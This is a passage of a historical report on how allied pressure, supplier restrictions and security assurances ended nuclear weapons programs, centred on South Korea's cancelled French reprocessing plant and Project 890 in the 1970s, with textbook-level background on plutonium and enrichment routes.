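# Alliance pressure, security guarantees and mutual inspection in ending nuclear weapons programs: South Korea, Taiwan, Sweden, Argentina and Brazil

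## Latent weapons capability and the two ways to stop it

Nuclear non-proliferation is the effort to keep more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Ten states have built them, and a larger number acquired some of the necessary plants and skills but went no further. South Korea, Taiwan, Sweden, Argentina and Brazil belong to this second group. Their governments worked towards the means to build a bomb at different times between 1945 and the 1990s, and each stopped.

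Other governments can try to end such a program in two ways. One is supply denial, which means refusing to sell or transfer the equipment, material or knowledge the program needs. The other is to use a demand-side lever, which is anything that changes how much a government wants a weapon, from a defence treaty to a reactor loan. A common account of the five cases credits demand-side levers alone. Whether it is right matters for nuclear policy and, more recently, for the debate over whether inducements could replace export controls on advanced AI chips.

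### Two routes to a bomb

The hardest part of building a nuclear weapon is usually getting the plutonium or highly enriched uranium for its core. Carlson (2021), a former head of Australia's safeguards office, calls the difficulty of producing these materials a major obstacle to proliferation.

The plutonium route starts in a reactor. Most of the uranium in reactor fuel is uranium-238, some of which absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium while the reactor runs. The plutonium stays inside the used fuel rods, mixed with leftover uranium and intensely radioactive waste. To extract it, a step called reprocessing, operators work behind heavy shielding to cut up the rods, dissolve them in acid and separate the plutonium chemically. Weapons engineers can then turn it into metal and shape a core, which conventional explosives compress until a chain reaction takes hold. The type of reactor also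 matters. Canada's CANDU reactor, which uses heavy water, can be refueled without shutting down. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* (Burr, 2017) shows from declassified cables that American officials thought it easier to divert used rods from a CANDU than from the more common light-water reactors.

The enrichment route needs no reactor. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that splits readily. Enrichment raises that share, today mostly by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while bombs typically use about 90 percent. The same kind of centrifuge can produce either. Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes well over half the work needed to reach weapons grade.

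A bomb requires only a small amount of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The reprocessing plant that South Korea tried to buy from France in the 1970s, officially for study and research, could have separated about 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous running.

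Both technologies also have civil uses. Enriched uranium fuels most of the world's power reactors, and reprocessing recovers plutonium and uranium for use in new fuel. Carlson notes that states seeking weapons have usually tried to build these plants in secret, but that a state can also build them openly as part of its power industry. Its stated reasons may be good ones. Russia holds more than 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. As a result, according to a commentary from RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, several countries are now considering building their own enrichment plants in case of a fuel shortage. An outsider cannot tell from the equipment in such a plant whether its owner will later want weapons.

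### Latent capability and hedging

A state has latent capability when it has the materials, plants and skills to build a weapon fairly quickly but has not built one. American officials once called this "nuclear pregnancy", according to Burr. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count a state as latent once it has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, used a similar rule and found that 31 countries reached latent capability between 1939 and 2012. Ten of them went on to build weapons.

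A government hedges when it deliberately keeps a latent capability so that it could build a weapon later if its circumstances got worse. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, treats hedging as one reason why the dozens of nuclear-armed states predicted in the 1960s never appeared, but gives the main credit to a political climate that the United States created.

A government can hedge without deciding to build a bomb, and some never decide whether to build one. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, borrows the term "nuclear ambivalence" for leaders who are undecided or torn, and whose scientists, generals and energy officials may want the same plant for different purposes. Asking what changed such a government's mind may wrongly assume that it had a single, settled aim.

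How quickly a latent state could act is also uncertain. In 1977 the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that Taiwan and Sweden could build a first bomb within a year, because both already had access to suitable material. They gave South Korea, Argentina and Brazil four years, roughly the time needed to build a reprocessing plant. Sagan notes that these estimates are based on American engineering experience and assume a competent, united government that meets no outside obstruction. Actual programs have gone more slowly. A 2005 survey by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, found that of 18 countries interested in centrifuge enrichment, only seven had produced significant amounts of enriched uranium, after an average of 14 years. Of 19 countries interested in reprocessing, 13 succeeded, after an average of ten years. Sagan warns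 against reading these averages as forecasts, since they mix rich industrial states with poor ones. Still, they may help explain why suppliers have leverage, because a government that cannot buy a plant may need most of a decade to build one.

### How supply denial works

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) of 1968 sets the basic international rules. Members that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise never to make or acquire one, and they accept IAEA inspection of all their peaceful nuclear work. In exchange, Article IV recognises their right to civil nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment and knowledge. The treaty does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing under inspection, and Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A state can therefore acquire latent capability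 without breaking the treaty.

IAEA safeguards are the accounting and inspections meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors check a state's records against what is in its plants, and the agency aims to detect a missing significant quantity within a set time. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, though in India, Israel and Pakistan they covered only particular plants and materials (*Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). Inspectors can report a suspected diversion, but they have no power to stop a government that has decided to build weapons.

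The Nuclear Suppliers Group deals with exports. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. The test exposed a gap in the NPT, which required safeguards on exported nuclear equipment but, as the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) explains, did nothing to discourage exporters from selling sensitive technology. Seven suppliers, including France, which had refused to sign the NPT, and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and agreed to show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The group now has 48 member governments. Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, describes its guidelines as voluntary, with members deciding by consensus, each government issuing its own export licences, and nobody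 checking whether it has applied the rules correctly. Members have required buyers to place all their nuclear activities under safeguards only since 1992. In 2008 they exempted India from that rule, and in return India agreed to separate its civil plants from its military ones and open the civil ones to inspection. Access to supplies can therefore also serve as an inducement for a country to give something up.

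Sweden had ended its weapons research by 1972, before the suppliers first met, and their first guidelines came during Washington's dispute with South Korea. Where supply denial played a part in either case, it came from individual governments putting pressure on particular sales.

Analysts disagree about how much denial can achieve. George Vest, a senior State Department official, thought at the time that the 1975 guidelines closed many loopholes but could not prevent a country from developing the technology by itself. The political scientist Jacques Hymans went further, arguing that nuclear know-how had spread so widely that supply controls were becoming less useful, and that stricter ones would mostly cause resentment. Sagan replied that Hymans relied on a poor count. It listed 48 capable states in 1992, based on indicators such as car manufacturing and experience with research reactors,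 and on the assumption that any country could buy uranium. It left out North Korea, which had already removed plutonium-bearing fuel from its reactor. Fuhrmann and Tkach's data partly support both sides. Of their 31 countries, 27 had foreign help with at least one enrichment or reprocessing plant, so suppliers had a chance to refuse nearly all of them at some point. But only 70 of the 241 plants had such help, so governments built most of them without it.

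### Why states want the bomb, and which levers follow

The measures likely to reduce a government's demand for nuclear weapons depend on why it wants them. Sagan (1996) set out three explanations in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* that scholars still argue with in most later work.

According to the security explanation, a state seeks the bomb when it faces a serious military threat that it cannot meet in another way. A strong state builds its own, and a weaker one looks for a nuclear-armed ally. An ally can respond to this motive with a security guarantee, a promise to defend the state if it is attacked. The guarantee is often backed by extended deterrence, the ally's threat to use its own forces, including nuclear ones, on the state's behalf. Its main weakness is that the protected state may doubt the promise. In 1959, Charles de Gaulle asked Dwight Eisenhower whether future American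 presidents would risk the destruction of their own cities to keep Paris free.

Under the domestic explanation, nuclear laboratories, parts of the armed forces or politicians in need of a popular success support a weapons program because they gain from it. Sagan's main example is India. Indira Gandhi approved the 1974 test on the advice of a few aides and scientists, the defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision about ten days before the test, and public support for Gandhi rose by a third in the month after it. If domestic support keeps programs alive, outsiders can try to strengthen the programs' domestic opponents. Sagan mentions deducting a suspect program's cost from international loans, finding other work for weapons scientists and supporting civilian control of the military.

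The third explanation is based on norms and treats the bomb as a symbol of what a modern or great power should have. France is the model case. Its leaders first decided to develop a weapon in 1954 and 1955, before the Suez crisis that people often cite as the cause. West Germany and Italy faced the same Soviet threat but did not develop one. By the 1990s the NPT had changed what carried prestige. Sagan argues that Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil partly because keeping them would have put it in the company of Iraq and North Korea, and because it could accept American money as help in honouring an international commitment rather than as payment for the weapons. On this explanation, the ways to stop a weapons program are treaty membership and other sources of status.

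Sagan conceded that the security explanation fits the largest number of cases. Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that security concerns also shape domestic politics and norms, so neither will reliably restrain an ally facing a growing nuclear threat. The choice between explanations matters in practice because their remedies can conflict. A guarantee that rests on American nuclear threats reassures an ally, but it also shows other states that great powers make such threats.

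The levers in the five cases fall into these groups:

| Lever | What happens | Motive it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Security guarantee | An ally promises protection, or makes an existing promise more believable | Security |
| Threat (alliance coercion) | An ally threatens to reduce or end protection or aid unless the program stops | Security, and the interests of officials who depend on the aid |
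| Civil or economic reward | The state gets reactors, fuel, loans or trade if it gives something up | Domestic interests, sometimes status |
| Mutual inspection | Rivals open their nuclear plants to each other | Security, by easing fear of the rival's program |
| Domestic politics | Opponents of the program gain influence, or a new government takes control of it | Domestic interests |

The groups overlap in practice. Only an ally that protects a country can threaten to stop protecting it, so guarantees and coercion tend to come from the same government, sometimes in the same meeting. Domestic change differs because foreigners can encourage it but seldom produce it.

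### Separating the two in the record

The question for each case is whether demand-side measures ended the program by themselves or worked only alongside supply denial. Three kinds of evidence help to answer it: whether the government lost access to a plant before or after it changed course, whether it could have built that plant at home, and what officials wrote at the time. The officials' writings are the most valuable. Sagan complained that scholars too often start from a decision not to build weapons and work backwards to the reduced threat that "must" have caused it, and Levite (2019) likewise warned that research on abandoned programs is only as good as its primary documents.

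Even good documents may not separate the two methods cleanly, because governments often used both at once. When State Department officials alerted Henry Kissinger to South Korea's program in late 1974, their report recommended both early cooperation with other nuclear suppliers and the use of American political leverage on Seoul.

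## South Korea, 1970–1976, and the cancelled reprocessing plant

Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled South Korea from the early 1960s until his assassination in 1979, started a nuclear weapons program because he doubted that the United States would keep defending his country. During 1975 American officials threatened his government, made it offers, and persuaded other countries to restrict what they sold to South Korea. In January 1976 Park cancelled the program's most important purchase, a French reprocessing plant, and that December he suspended the program itself.

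### Doubts about American protection

In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw an army division from South Korea, a cut of 20,000 from the 63,000 American troops there. This fitted the Nixon Doctrine of 1969. The Defense Department's *Limited Retrenchment in East Asia* explains that the doctrine called on American allies to take more responsibility for their own defence, with American aid and training. Park objected strongly. Burr cites the historian Se Young Jang, who identified the withdrawal as a major catalyst for Park's decision to seek nuclear weapons.

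Park already thought Washington was weak in dealing with North Korea. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) lists the reasons. In January 1968 North Korean commandos raided the Blue House, the South Korean president's office, and two days later North Korea seized the American ship USS *Pueblo*. In 1969 North Korea attacked an American spy plane, and Nixon prepared to retaliate but took no military action. Two years later Nixon opened relations with China without consulting Seoul. In February 1973 Henry Kissinger told the South Korean foreign minister that his country needed to build up its military and rely on itself.

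Park left little direct evidence of his reasoning, and his papers may not survive. But in June 1975 he told *The Washington Post* that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if the United States removed its "nuclear umbrella". The National Security Council's *ROK Weapons Plans* (1975), a telegram to the American embassy in Seoul dated 3 March, had already attributed the weapons effort partly to reduced Korean confidence in the American commitment.

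The fall of Saigon on 30 April 1975 cannot have been the original cause of South Korea's weapons program, though accounts of the program often mention it. By then the program was already running and South Korea had signed the contract for the French plant. South Vietnam's collapse showed Park an American ally falling after American troops had left, and it may have made him more determined, as Burr suggests.

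### Project 890

The most detailed account of the program comes from a CIA report of June 1978, which Hayes and Moon summarise. From 1972 one physicist, helped by an explosives technician, worked on a bomb design at the Agency for Defense Development, the military's research body. Park authorised a proper design effort in December 1974. By 1975 the agency had separate teams for missiles, nuclear warheads and chemical warheads, under the code name Project 890.

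The nuclear team had about 50 scientists and technicians. According to the CIA, it suffered from "internal squabbling and technical incompetence" and made little apparent progress. The missile team had more than 250 people by mid-1976. It was redesigning the Nike Hercules, an American anti-aircraft missile, to hit ground targets up to 350 kilometres away. Nobody in the government wrote a study of the arguments for and against having nuclear weapons, or worked out who would control them.

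The CIA concluded that Park wanted the capacity to build nuclear bombs, as a "precautionary measure carrying a tolerable level of risk", but had not decided to build them. This was hedging, though it went further than owning a plant with civil uses, because a team was designing a warhead. American officials argued about this at the time. In November 1975 the State Department's scientific bureau thought Park might only be preparing a contingent capability, and asked how hard Washington could fairly press a member of the NPT. The department's intelligence bureau replied that the plant was essential to a weapons capability, whatever Park intended at the time.

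Estimates of how soon South Korea could have a bomb varied widely. A State Department report in late 1974 suggested 1980, if the country violated its safeguards. The Director of Central Intelligence's *South Korean Capabilities for Nuclear Weapons Development* (1975), an interagency study from January, put the first device at least ten years away. The estimates probably differ partly because they assumed different routes to a bomb. The January study considered how South Korea could get plutonium without violating safeguards on foreign reactors. The country would first have to learn from a Canadian reactor and then build its own copy, which might be ready by mid-1987. It would also need heavy water, uranium free of safeguards and a plant to separate the plutonium.

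The study considered technology the most serious constraint, which made foreign suppliers important. Money was less of an obstacle. The study estimated that a program based on a home-built power reactor would cost about $100 million a year, or 3 to 4 percent of projected government spending in 1975. A smaller program, making one or two weapons a year, might cost $200 million in total before the first test.

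### The French plant and its plutonium

South Korea began looking for reprocessing technology in January 1972. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) uses Korean archives to trace the search. South Korea first approached two American companies and a Japanese one, but American opposition discouraged the attempt. In May 1972 it turned to France, whose atomic energy commission wanted export customers. The two sides exchanged a memorandum in October 1974, and on 12 April 1975 South Korea signed a contract with the French engineering company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles.

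At full capacity, the plant could have produced 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki, which contained about 6 kilograms. By the IAEA's more cautious figure of 8 kilograms per bomb, that would have been enough for two and a half.

These figures describe what the plant could process, but South Korea did not yet have the used fuel to supply it. Its two small research reactors were unsuitable for producing weapons plutonium. Its first power reactor, Kori-1, was under construction and due for completion in 1976, with Kori-2 to follow in 1979. Both were American designs that would run on American fuel. South Korea had also agreed to buy a Canadian CANDU reactor, from which it would be easier to divert plutonium unnoticed. To make three bombs a year, South Korea would have had to run its reactors for several years and break its agreements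 with the countries that supplied the fuel.

### Closing off supplies

Washington first tried to keep sensitive technology from South Korea. The March 1975 telegram set out this measure and two others: pressing South Korea to ratify the NPT and watching its nuclear sites more closely. Officials thought the supply restrictions would slow the program and make it more expensive, even where South Korea could find another seller, and would indirectly show Park that Washington knew what he was doing. They did not expect the restrictions to stop the program completely.

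Canada was the first supplier to use its leverage. It had been negotiating to sell South Korea a research reactor as well as a CANDU power reactor, but the research reactor was the type that had produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test. Choi and Lee report that Canada ended the research reactor talks at Washington's request. Canada also made NPT ratification a condition of the CANDU sale, and South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975, seven years after it opened for signature. Canada then obtained a veto over the reprocessing of any fuel used in the CANDU.

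The United States wanted the same veto over fuel from Kori-1 and Kori-2. Its nuclear cooperation agreement with South Korea did not clearly give it one, so in June 1975 the State Department sent Seoul an interpretation of the agreement that did. Seoul accepted it in July. In a memo to Kissinger later that month, Lodal and Elliott, the National Security Council aides handling the matter, called the interpretation "tortured".

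By the middle of 1975, South Korea had accepted that it could not reprocess fuel from its American reactors or its planned Canadian one without permission. American officials still wanted to stop the plant, because a government that owned one could break its promises later, and some members of Congress were already dismissing such promises as "paper assurances". South Korea was also in talks to buy two French power reactors, and the State Department doubted that France would stop it from reprocessing their fuel in a French-built plant.

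One country's refusal to supply missile technology could easily fail. When Washington opposed the purchase of a Lockheed plant for making rocket propellant, South Korea's Agency for Defense Development bought the manufacturing technology from a French company instead. The United States did obtain a South Korean promise to limit the missile's range to 180 kilometres, about half what the engineers wanted.

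### Two refusals

Kissinger's staff were divided on whether to ask South Korea directly to cancel the French contract. The State Department wanted to, and *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, which Lodal and Elliott sent to Kissinger in July 1975, set out its proposal. Under this plan, Richard Sneider, the ambassador in Seoul, would ask the government to drop the reprocessing plant, warn that it could jeopardise a pending Export-Import Bank loan for the Kori-2 reactor, and offer support for a regional plant shared by several countries.

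The two aides expected this to work for a while. South Korea would not need reprocessing for its power industry for several years, so both its energy officials and its weapons advocates might agree to wait if the alternative was losing their reactors. They were pessimistic about the longer term because the "basic incentives" to build a weapon would remain, and South Korea could find another supplier or eventually build its own plant. They also criticised the State Department for assuming it could keep the dispute separate from the defence relationship. In another note from that month, cited by Burr, they observed that Seoul felt it needed long-term nuclear guarantees, which Washington could not provide.

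France had said it would not object to South Korea cancelling the plant if someone repaid Saint-Gobain the $4 million it had spent. If Washington paid directly, it would look to Congress like "buying them off", and South Korea was already unhappy about cuts to its military aid. The aides concluded that the United States would have to make Seoul bear the cost or ignore the French demand.

Kissinger hesitated, then approved the approach. On 8 September the acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, rejected Sneider's request. He said the plant was for "study and research purposes", that cancellation would damage South Korea's credibility with France, and that Japan was doing the same thing without having ratified the NPT. Japan was in fact buying a much larger plant from the French. Sneider reported that this difference in treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw", and suspected Washington would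 have to confront Park himself.

The South Korean ambassador in Washington, Hahm Pyong-choon, was more open to the American argument. In October he told the deputy secretary of state that the plant was too small to make weapons material. When American officials gave him the figure of 20 kilograms a year, Hahm admitted that the point was "devastating" and that Seoul might have to cancel if Washington insisted. His government still refused again on 23 October. Lho said that cancellation was impossible at that stage, but that South Korea would welcome American inspection of the plant.

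### The November options paper

On 18 November two of Kissinger's senior advisers proposed a tougher approach. In *Korean Reprocessing*, Habib and Lord (1975) compared several courses of action and argued that there was "an element of bluff" in the Korean position. They thought Seoul expected Washington to give way and had not faced the possible consequences of building the plant.

Washington could accept the plant under special controls. American officials would have unimpeded access to it, South Korea would limit its stock of plutonium, and the United States could buy any plutonium meant for reactors and return it only as finished fuel rods. In exchange, the Kori-2 credits would go ahead. The State Department's scientific bureau considered this a reasonable compromise if South Korea persisted. Other officials pointed out that Park could end the arrangement at any time and keep the plant,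 and that Washington might then have to keep troops in the country indefinitely in return for his restraint. They also recalled that Israel had restricted American visits to its Dimona reactor until Washington gave up the visits.

Sneider preferred to ask Park to postpone the plant for two or three years while hinting that the United States understood his interest in a future nuclear option. If Park feared that Washington would withdraw its nuclear protection, Sneider would offer to discuss this with him. Of the proposals, this one dealt most directly with Park's motive. Habib and Lord rejected it because it would appear to condone a weapons program, which they thought contrary to the spirit of the NPT, and because Park could later use the threat of a bomb to stop American troops from leaving. They kept in reserve an unconditional five-year moratorium, which might delay a Korean weapon from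 the early 1980s to the middle of the decade.

Habib and Lord recommended that the United States demand cancellation again, with specific penalties and help from Canada and France. On 2 December Kissinger agreed. Sneider would see the prime minister first and Park only if necessary, and Kissinger would consider the other options afterwards.

The table gives the terms approved for these talks, together with the offer on fuel plants that followed later in December.

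| Subject | If South Korea kept the plant | If it cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Kori-2 reactor | Washington would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in Export-Import Bank credits | The credits could proceed, subject to Congress |
| Reprocessing of American-supplied fuel | No permission to do it in South Korea | Still no permission, but access to reprocessing services elsewhere and support for a share in a regional plant |
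| Government nuclear cooperation | Going ahead "could seriously affect" it | More non-sensitive technology, and training for Korean scientists |
| Fuel fabrication | No help offered | Washington would explore commercial plants in South Korea for making reactor fuel |

The $249 million equaled about 9 percent of South Korea's projected government spending in 1975. The threat to withdraw it was credible because congressional committees had already told the State Department that they were unlikely to approve the credits unless South Korea cancelled the plant. Washington did not, however, threaten to break existing contracts to supply fuel for Kori-1 and Kori-2, or to end private American nuclear trade.

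Habib and Lord acknowledged a weakness in these penalties. French companies were offering reactors, and South Korea could replace American ones if France was willing to sell. The effect of withholding American civil nuclear help therefore depended on what other suppliers did.

### December 1975 and the cancellation

The pressure increased quickly. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Sneider told the deputy prime minister on 10 December that buying the plant would have "very adverse implications". The State Department's *Korean Reprocessing* (1975) records that the acting secretary of state supported Sneider's efforts by calling in Ambassador Hahm two days later.

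South Korean officials then asked for details of the civil nuclear help on offer. The State Department's telegram of 19 December, *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), gives the American reply. The department thought the question might mean that Seoul was reconsidering, but it also suspected that Seoul was trying to get more and more American commitments while only deferring the plant. It told Sneider to see Park as soon as possible if Seoul did not agree to cancel. Washington would discuss the details of any reward only after South Korea gave an assurance that it would abandon the plant, but it was willing to consider a way for Park to save face.

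Sneider also worried about how Park would take a defeat. In a cable of 5 January, *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (American Embassy Seoul, 1976), he said he thought Washington could discourage the program without a confrontation and a "humiliating loss of face and prestige" for Park. By 14 January he was reporting progress, and South Korea cancelled the contract before the end of the month.

The rewards that followed were modest. American and Korean officials met in February and June 1976 to discuss more nuclear help, and Choi and Lee report that South Korea received some. But the two governments held no further talks on revising their nuclear cooperation agreement, which South Korea had long found restrictive.

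### Did Washington threaten the alliance?

Accounts disagree about whether the United States threatened to stop defending South Korea. The November memo says its approach did not include "threats to our political and security relationship". But Hayes and Moon, drawing on a study by Sung Gul Hong, write that Washington threatened to rupture the alliance, particularly after 1975.

The November documents are less clear than that sentence suggests. The talking points attached to the memo warned that if others thought South Korea could produce plutonium independently, this "could seriously affect our political and security relationships". The options paper said that doubts about Korean intentions would inevitably affect Washington's ability to sustain the overall relationship. It also suggested, in discussing a moratorium, that Park might prefer delay to risking "a premature disruption of the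 US security commitment". The telegram of 19 December asked whether South Korea was ready to risk the two countries' "mutuality of interest" as well as the offer of nuclear help.

American officials could therefore tell Seoul that the plant would damage the alliance without saying that they themselves would end it. This was partly true, because Congress had to approve much of the support South Korea received. The difference may have mattered little to a government that depended on American troops. Hahm had already warned his superiors that the French contract endangered the wider relationship with the United States. According to the CIA's 1978 report, a group of officials who had passively accepted the weapons program began to oppose it in late 1975, and their decisive argument was that it threatened the alliance. The group included officials from the foreign ministry, the economic planning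 board and the national electricity company, which needed the American reactors. Hayes and Moon caution that the CIA may have misread some of these people. It counted Park's adviser O Won-chol among the opponents, while other accounts describe O as one of the program's protectors.

The evidence of an explicit threat is stronger for 1976 than for 1975. Hayes and Moon report that American officials told senior Korean officials directly that the program endangered the alliance, and they link this to the suspension in December 1976. They also mention an American military warning from early that year, but describe it as a threat to end support for nuclear power. Some records that might settle the question were still closed when Burr published in 2017, including part of an August 1975 meeting between Park and the American defence secretary, James Schlesinger, and key conversations from that December.

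The available documents suggest that the contract ended after the United States explicitly threatened civil nuclear aid and gave a deliberate but vaguer warning about the alliance. This fits Cleary's comparative finding in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* that governments are most likely to give up enrichment and reprocessing when they consider their relationship with the United States vital and believe that these activities threaten it. That belief can be enough without an ultimatum. Washington was also pressing Taiwan over its nuclear work in the same period.

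### What France did

Choi and Lee argue that South Korea gave up the reprocessing plant when it realised that France would not deliver it. Most accounts of the cancellation concentrate instead on Washington and Seoul.

The French government was divided. Its atomic energy commission and Gaullist politicians favoured nuclear exports, which brought in money and showed France's independence from the United States. One French official, however, had told the Americans that there "wasn't much money in reprocessing sales". President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted better relations with Washington, including technical help with French missiles. He was reluctant to cancel the Korean contract himself because the Gaullists would accuse him of obeying the Americans, so he asked President Ford to get South Korea to withdraw.

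The exporters carried on for several months. In September 1975 the IAEA approved a safeguards agreement covering the plant, and in October Saint-Gobain assembled a team of technicians, but Giscard still withheld the final authorisation. Between 10 and 12 December, Joo Jae-yang of South Korea's atomic energy institute met the company's representative in Japan to ask about the delay, and learned that the French president feared South Korea's aims were not purely peaceful. Seoul sent assurances, but Giscard did not give the authorisation.

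Joo's report on this meeting is valuable because a Korean official wrote it while the decision was still open. It shows that South Korea knew before cancelling that its French supplier was wavering, but not that French hesitation mattered more than American pressure, which peaked in the same weeks. According to Korean foreign ministry files described in *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon, 2008), Park made his decision because of strong American opposition. Some historians also believe that Park was willing to give up the plant before January and held out to get more in return.

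The two explanations are compatible. American diplomacy helped cause the French delay, since Washington had shared its concerns with Paris and was negotiating export guidelines with it. The delay then made the American threats more effective. If France had been ready to build the plant and sell reactors, Park could have lost the $249 million in credits and still had a source of plutonium and a growing power industry. Because France was delaying, he risked losing the credits for a plant he might never receive.

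South Korea also could not easily have built the plant itself. The January 1975 intelligence study had stressed the country's technical weaknesses, and by November American officials believed that Koreans working on the program were "sobered" by the obstacles. The officials expected the loss of the French plant to be a major setback for the program. Three years later the CIA noted that South Korea could get a reprocessing plant only by building one, because the United States had blocked the foreign suppliers.

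### Why Park suspended Project 890

The warhead and missile teams kept working for most of 1976. Park suspended Project 890 in December, almost a year after cancelling the French contract. According to the CIA's 1978 report, American pressure contributed to the suspension, but Park's willingness to stop was "strongly conditioned" by the South Korean weapons agency's poor performance and by the lack of any immediate need for nuclear weapons. The weapons agency had not produced a prototype missile by then. The loss of the French plant probably added to the case for stopping, since it left the warhead designers with no early prospect of plutonium.

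Hayes and Moon give the main credit to American demonstrations of commitment. In June 1975 Schlesinger spoke publicly about using nuclear weapons against North Korea. He met Park in August, and the two agreed that American and South Korean forces could deal with a North Korean attack without nuclear weapons, and that Seoul was more vulnerable to a nuclear strike than Pyongyang. That year American commanders also revised their war plan to provide for a short war in which allied forces would advance into the North.

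These efforts appear to have had some effect before the French contract ended. In its security report for 1975, the Blue House (1976) wrote that American guarantees had wavered after the Vietnam War, but that statements by Ford, Kissinger and Schlesinger showed no change in the commitment to defend South Korea. Park's office produced the report in the month he cancelled the plant. It may overstate his private confidence, but it is at least a Korean source from the time.

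The United States gave a larger demonstration in August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two American soldiers at Panmunjom, in the border zone, in a dispute over a poplar tree that blocked American guards' view. Washington sent warships to the North Korean coast and flew B-52 bombers on daily practice runs that North Korean radar could detect, while troops cut the tree down. The American commander had permission to fire on North Korean barracks if anyone interfered. According to Hayes and Moon, the response went beyond what Park had expected. It came too late to affect the French contract, but it may have influenced the decision to suspend Project 890 four months later.

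It is hard to say how much this reassurance contributed. None of the options in the November paper offered South Korea a new security guarantee in exchange for giving up the plant, and American officials took most of these military steps for other reasons. But the CIA concluded in 1978 that confidence in American protection, together with the threat from North Korea, would matter most in any future South Korean decision on nuclear weapons. By then President Jimmy Carter was planning to withdraw American ground troops and nuclear weapons from South Korea, and the missile engineers had been back at work since September 1977.

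## South Korea since 1977, and whether the restraint has lasted

Carter took office on 20 January 1977, about a month after Park suspended Project 890. Within a week he ordered officials to plan the removal of American nuclear weapons and the Second Infantry Division from South Korea. According to Han's *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons*, Carter told a news conference on 9 March that the weapons and troops would leave over five years. Park had started the weapons program after the United States withdrew one of its two divisions from South Korea, and he now expected it to withdraw the other.

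### Carter's plan and its reversal

In May 1977 South Korean officials began to speak openly about a South Korean nuclear bomb, and the press reported their speeches. The CIA concluded that Park's government wanted to reassure the public and make Carter reconsider. The agency saw no real debate inside the government about acquiring weapons, and no new secret research to support such a program.

American analysts had doubts about the plan too. In an August 1977 memorandum quoted by Hayes and Moon, the CIA warned that Seoul would take a complete nuclear withdrawal as evidence that Washington did not intend to use nuclear weapons in a future Korean war. The CIA expected that Park would then become more determined to rely on his own forces. It also described what South Korea could lose in an open break over nuclear weapons, including American credits for buying arms.

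Carter withdrew only about 1,000 troops in September 1977 and another 500 in November 1978. He suspended further withdrawals in 1979, after American intelligence had sharply raised its estimate of the North Korean army. Park's nuclear hints probably did not cause this reversal. Hayes and Moon argue that American officials were already resisting the plan for wider strategic reasons, and that Park's hints mainly lost him their trust. In 1978 the United States and South Korea had created a Combined Forces Command, which placed South Korean troops under an American general and made it almost certain that the United States would be in any Korean war from the start. Hayes and Moon count this among the reasons Park held back.

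Park suspended Project 890 before Carter took office, so Carter's change of mind can at most help explain why Park did not restart it. Some accounts, including the Pulitzer Center's *If It Wanted To, South Korea Could Build Its Own Bomb* (2018), instead date the end of the program to Carter's change of mind.

### What continued after 1976

By June 1978 the CIA had found no evidence that South Koreans were designing or making a nuclear weapon or stockpiling material for one. It had also found no current attempt to acquire a reprocessing plant or an enrichment capability.

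It did find many of the same people doing related work. The warhead designers had moved to conventional high explosives. This preserved a useful skill, because the hardest part of designing a plutonium bomb is arranging explosives that squeeze the core evenly from all sides. South Korea had acquired some of the instruments needed to test such a system, though the CIA did not know where they were. The missile engineers test-fired their modified Nike Hercules in April 1978. The CIA believed they were less interested in deploying it than in persuading Park to approve a missile with a range of 300 to 500 kilometres, to be ready by about 1985.

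Work on nuclear fuel was more restricted. In 1977, at American insistence, the government ordered its new fuel institute to examine used fuel rods without reprocessing them. Han reports suspicions that the institute studied reprocessing and enrichment anyway, and credits American and IAEA monitoring with ensuring that little came of it. The CIA also noticed that South Korea had bought laser systems, which might be the start of a small enrichment effort. Lasers can separate uranium-235 by exciting its atoms but not those of uranium-238. South Korea had shown no interest in the methods used by commercial enrichment plants, which made a weapons motive more plausible.

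According to the CIA, South Korea's leaders tolerated this work because it kept their options open without committing them to a bomb. They still lacked plutonium. South Korea had invested about $5 billion, largely from American export credits, in light-water reactors whose used fuel would contain plenty of it. But the American and Canadian vetoes on reprocessing remained in force, and diverting even a few fuel assemblies carried a high risk of detection. The supply restrictions of 1975 and 1976 therefore still mattered when Carter's plan gave Park a new reason to want a weapon.

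### Chun's closures

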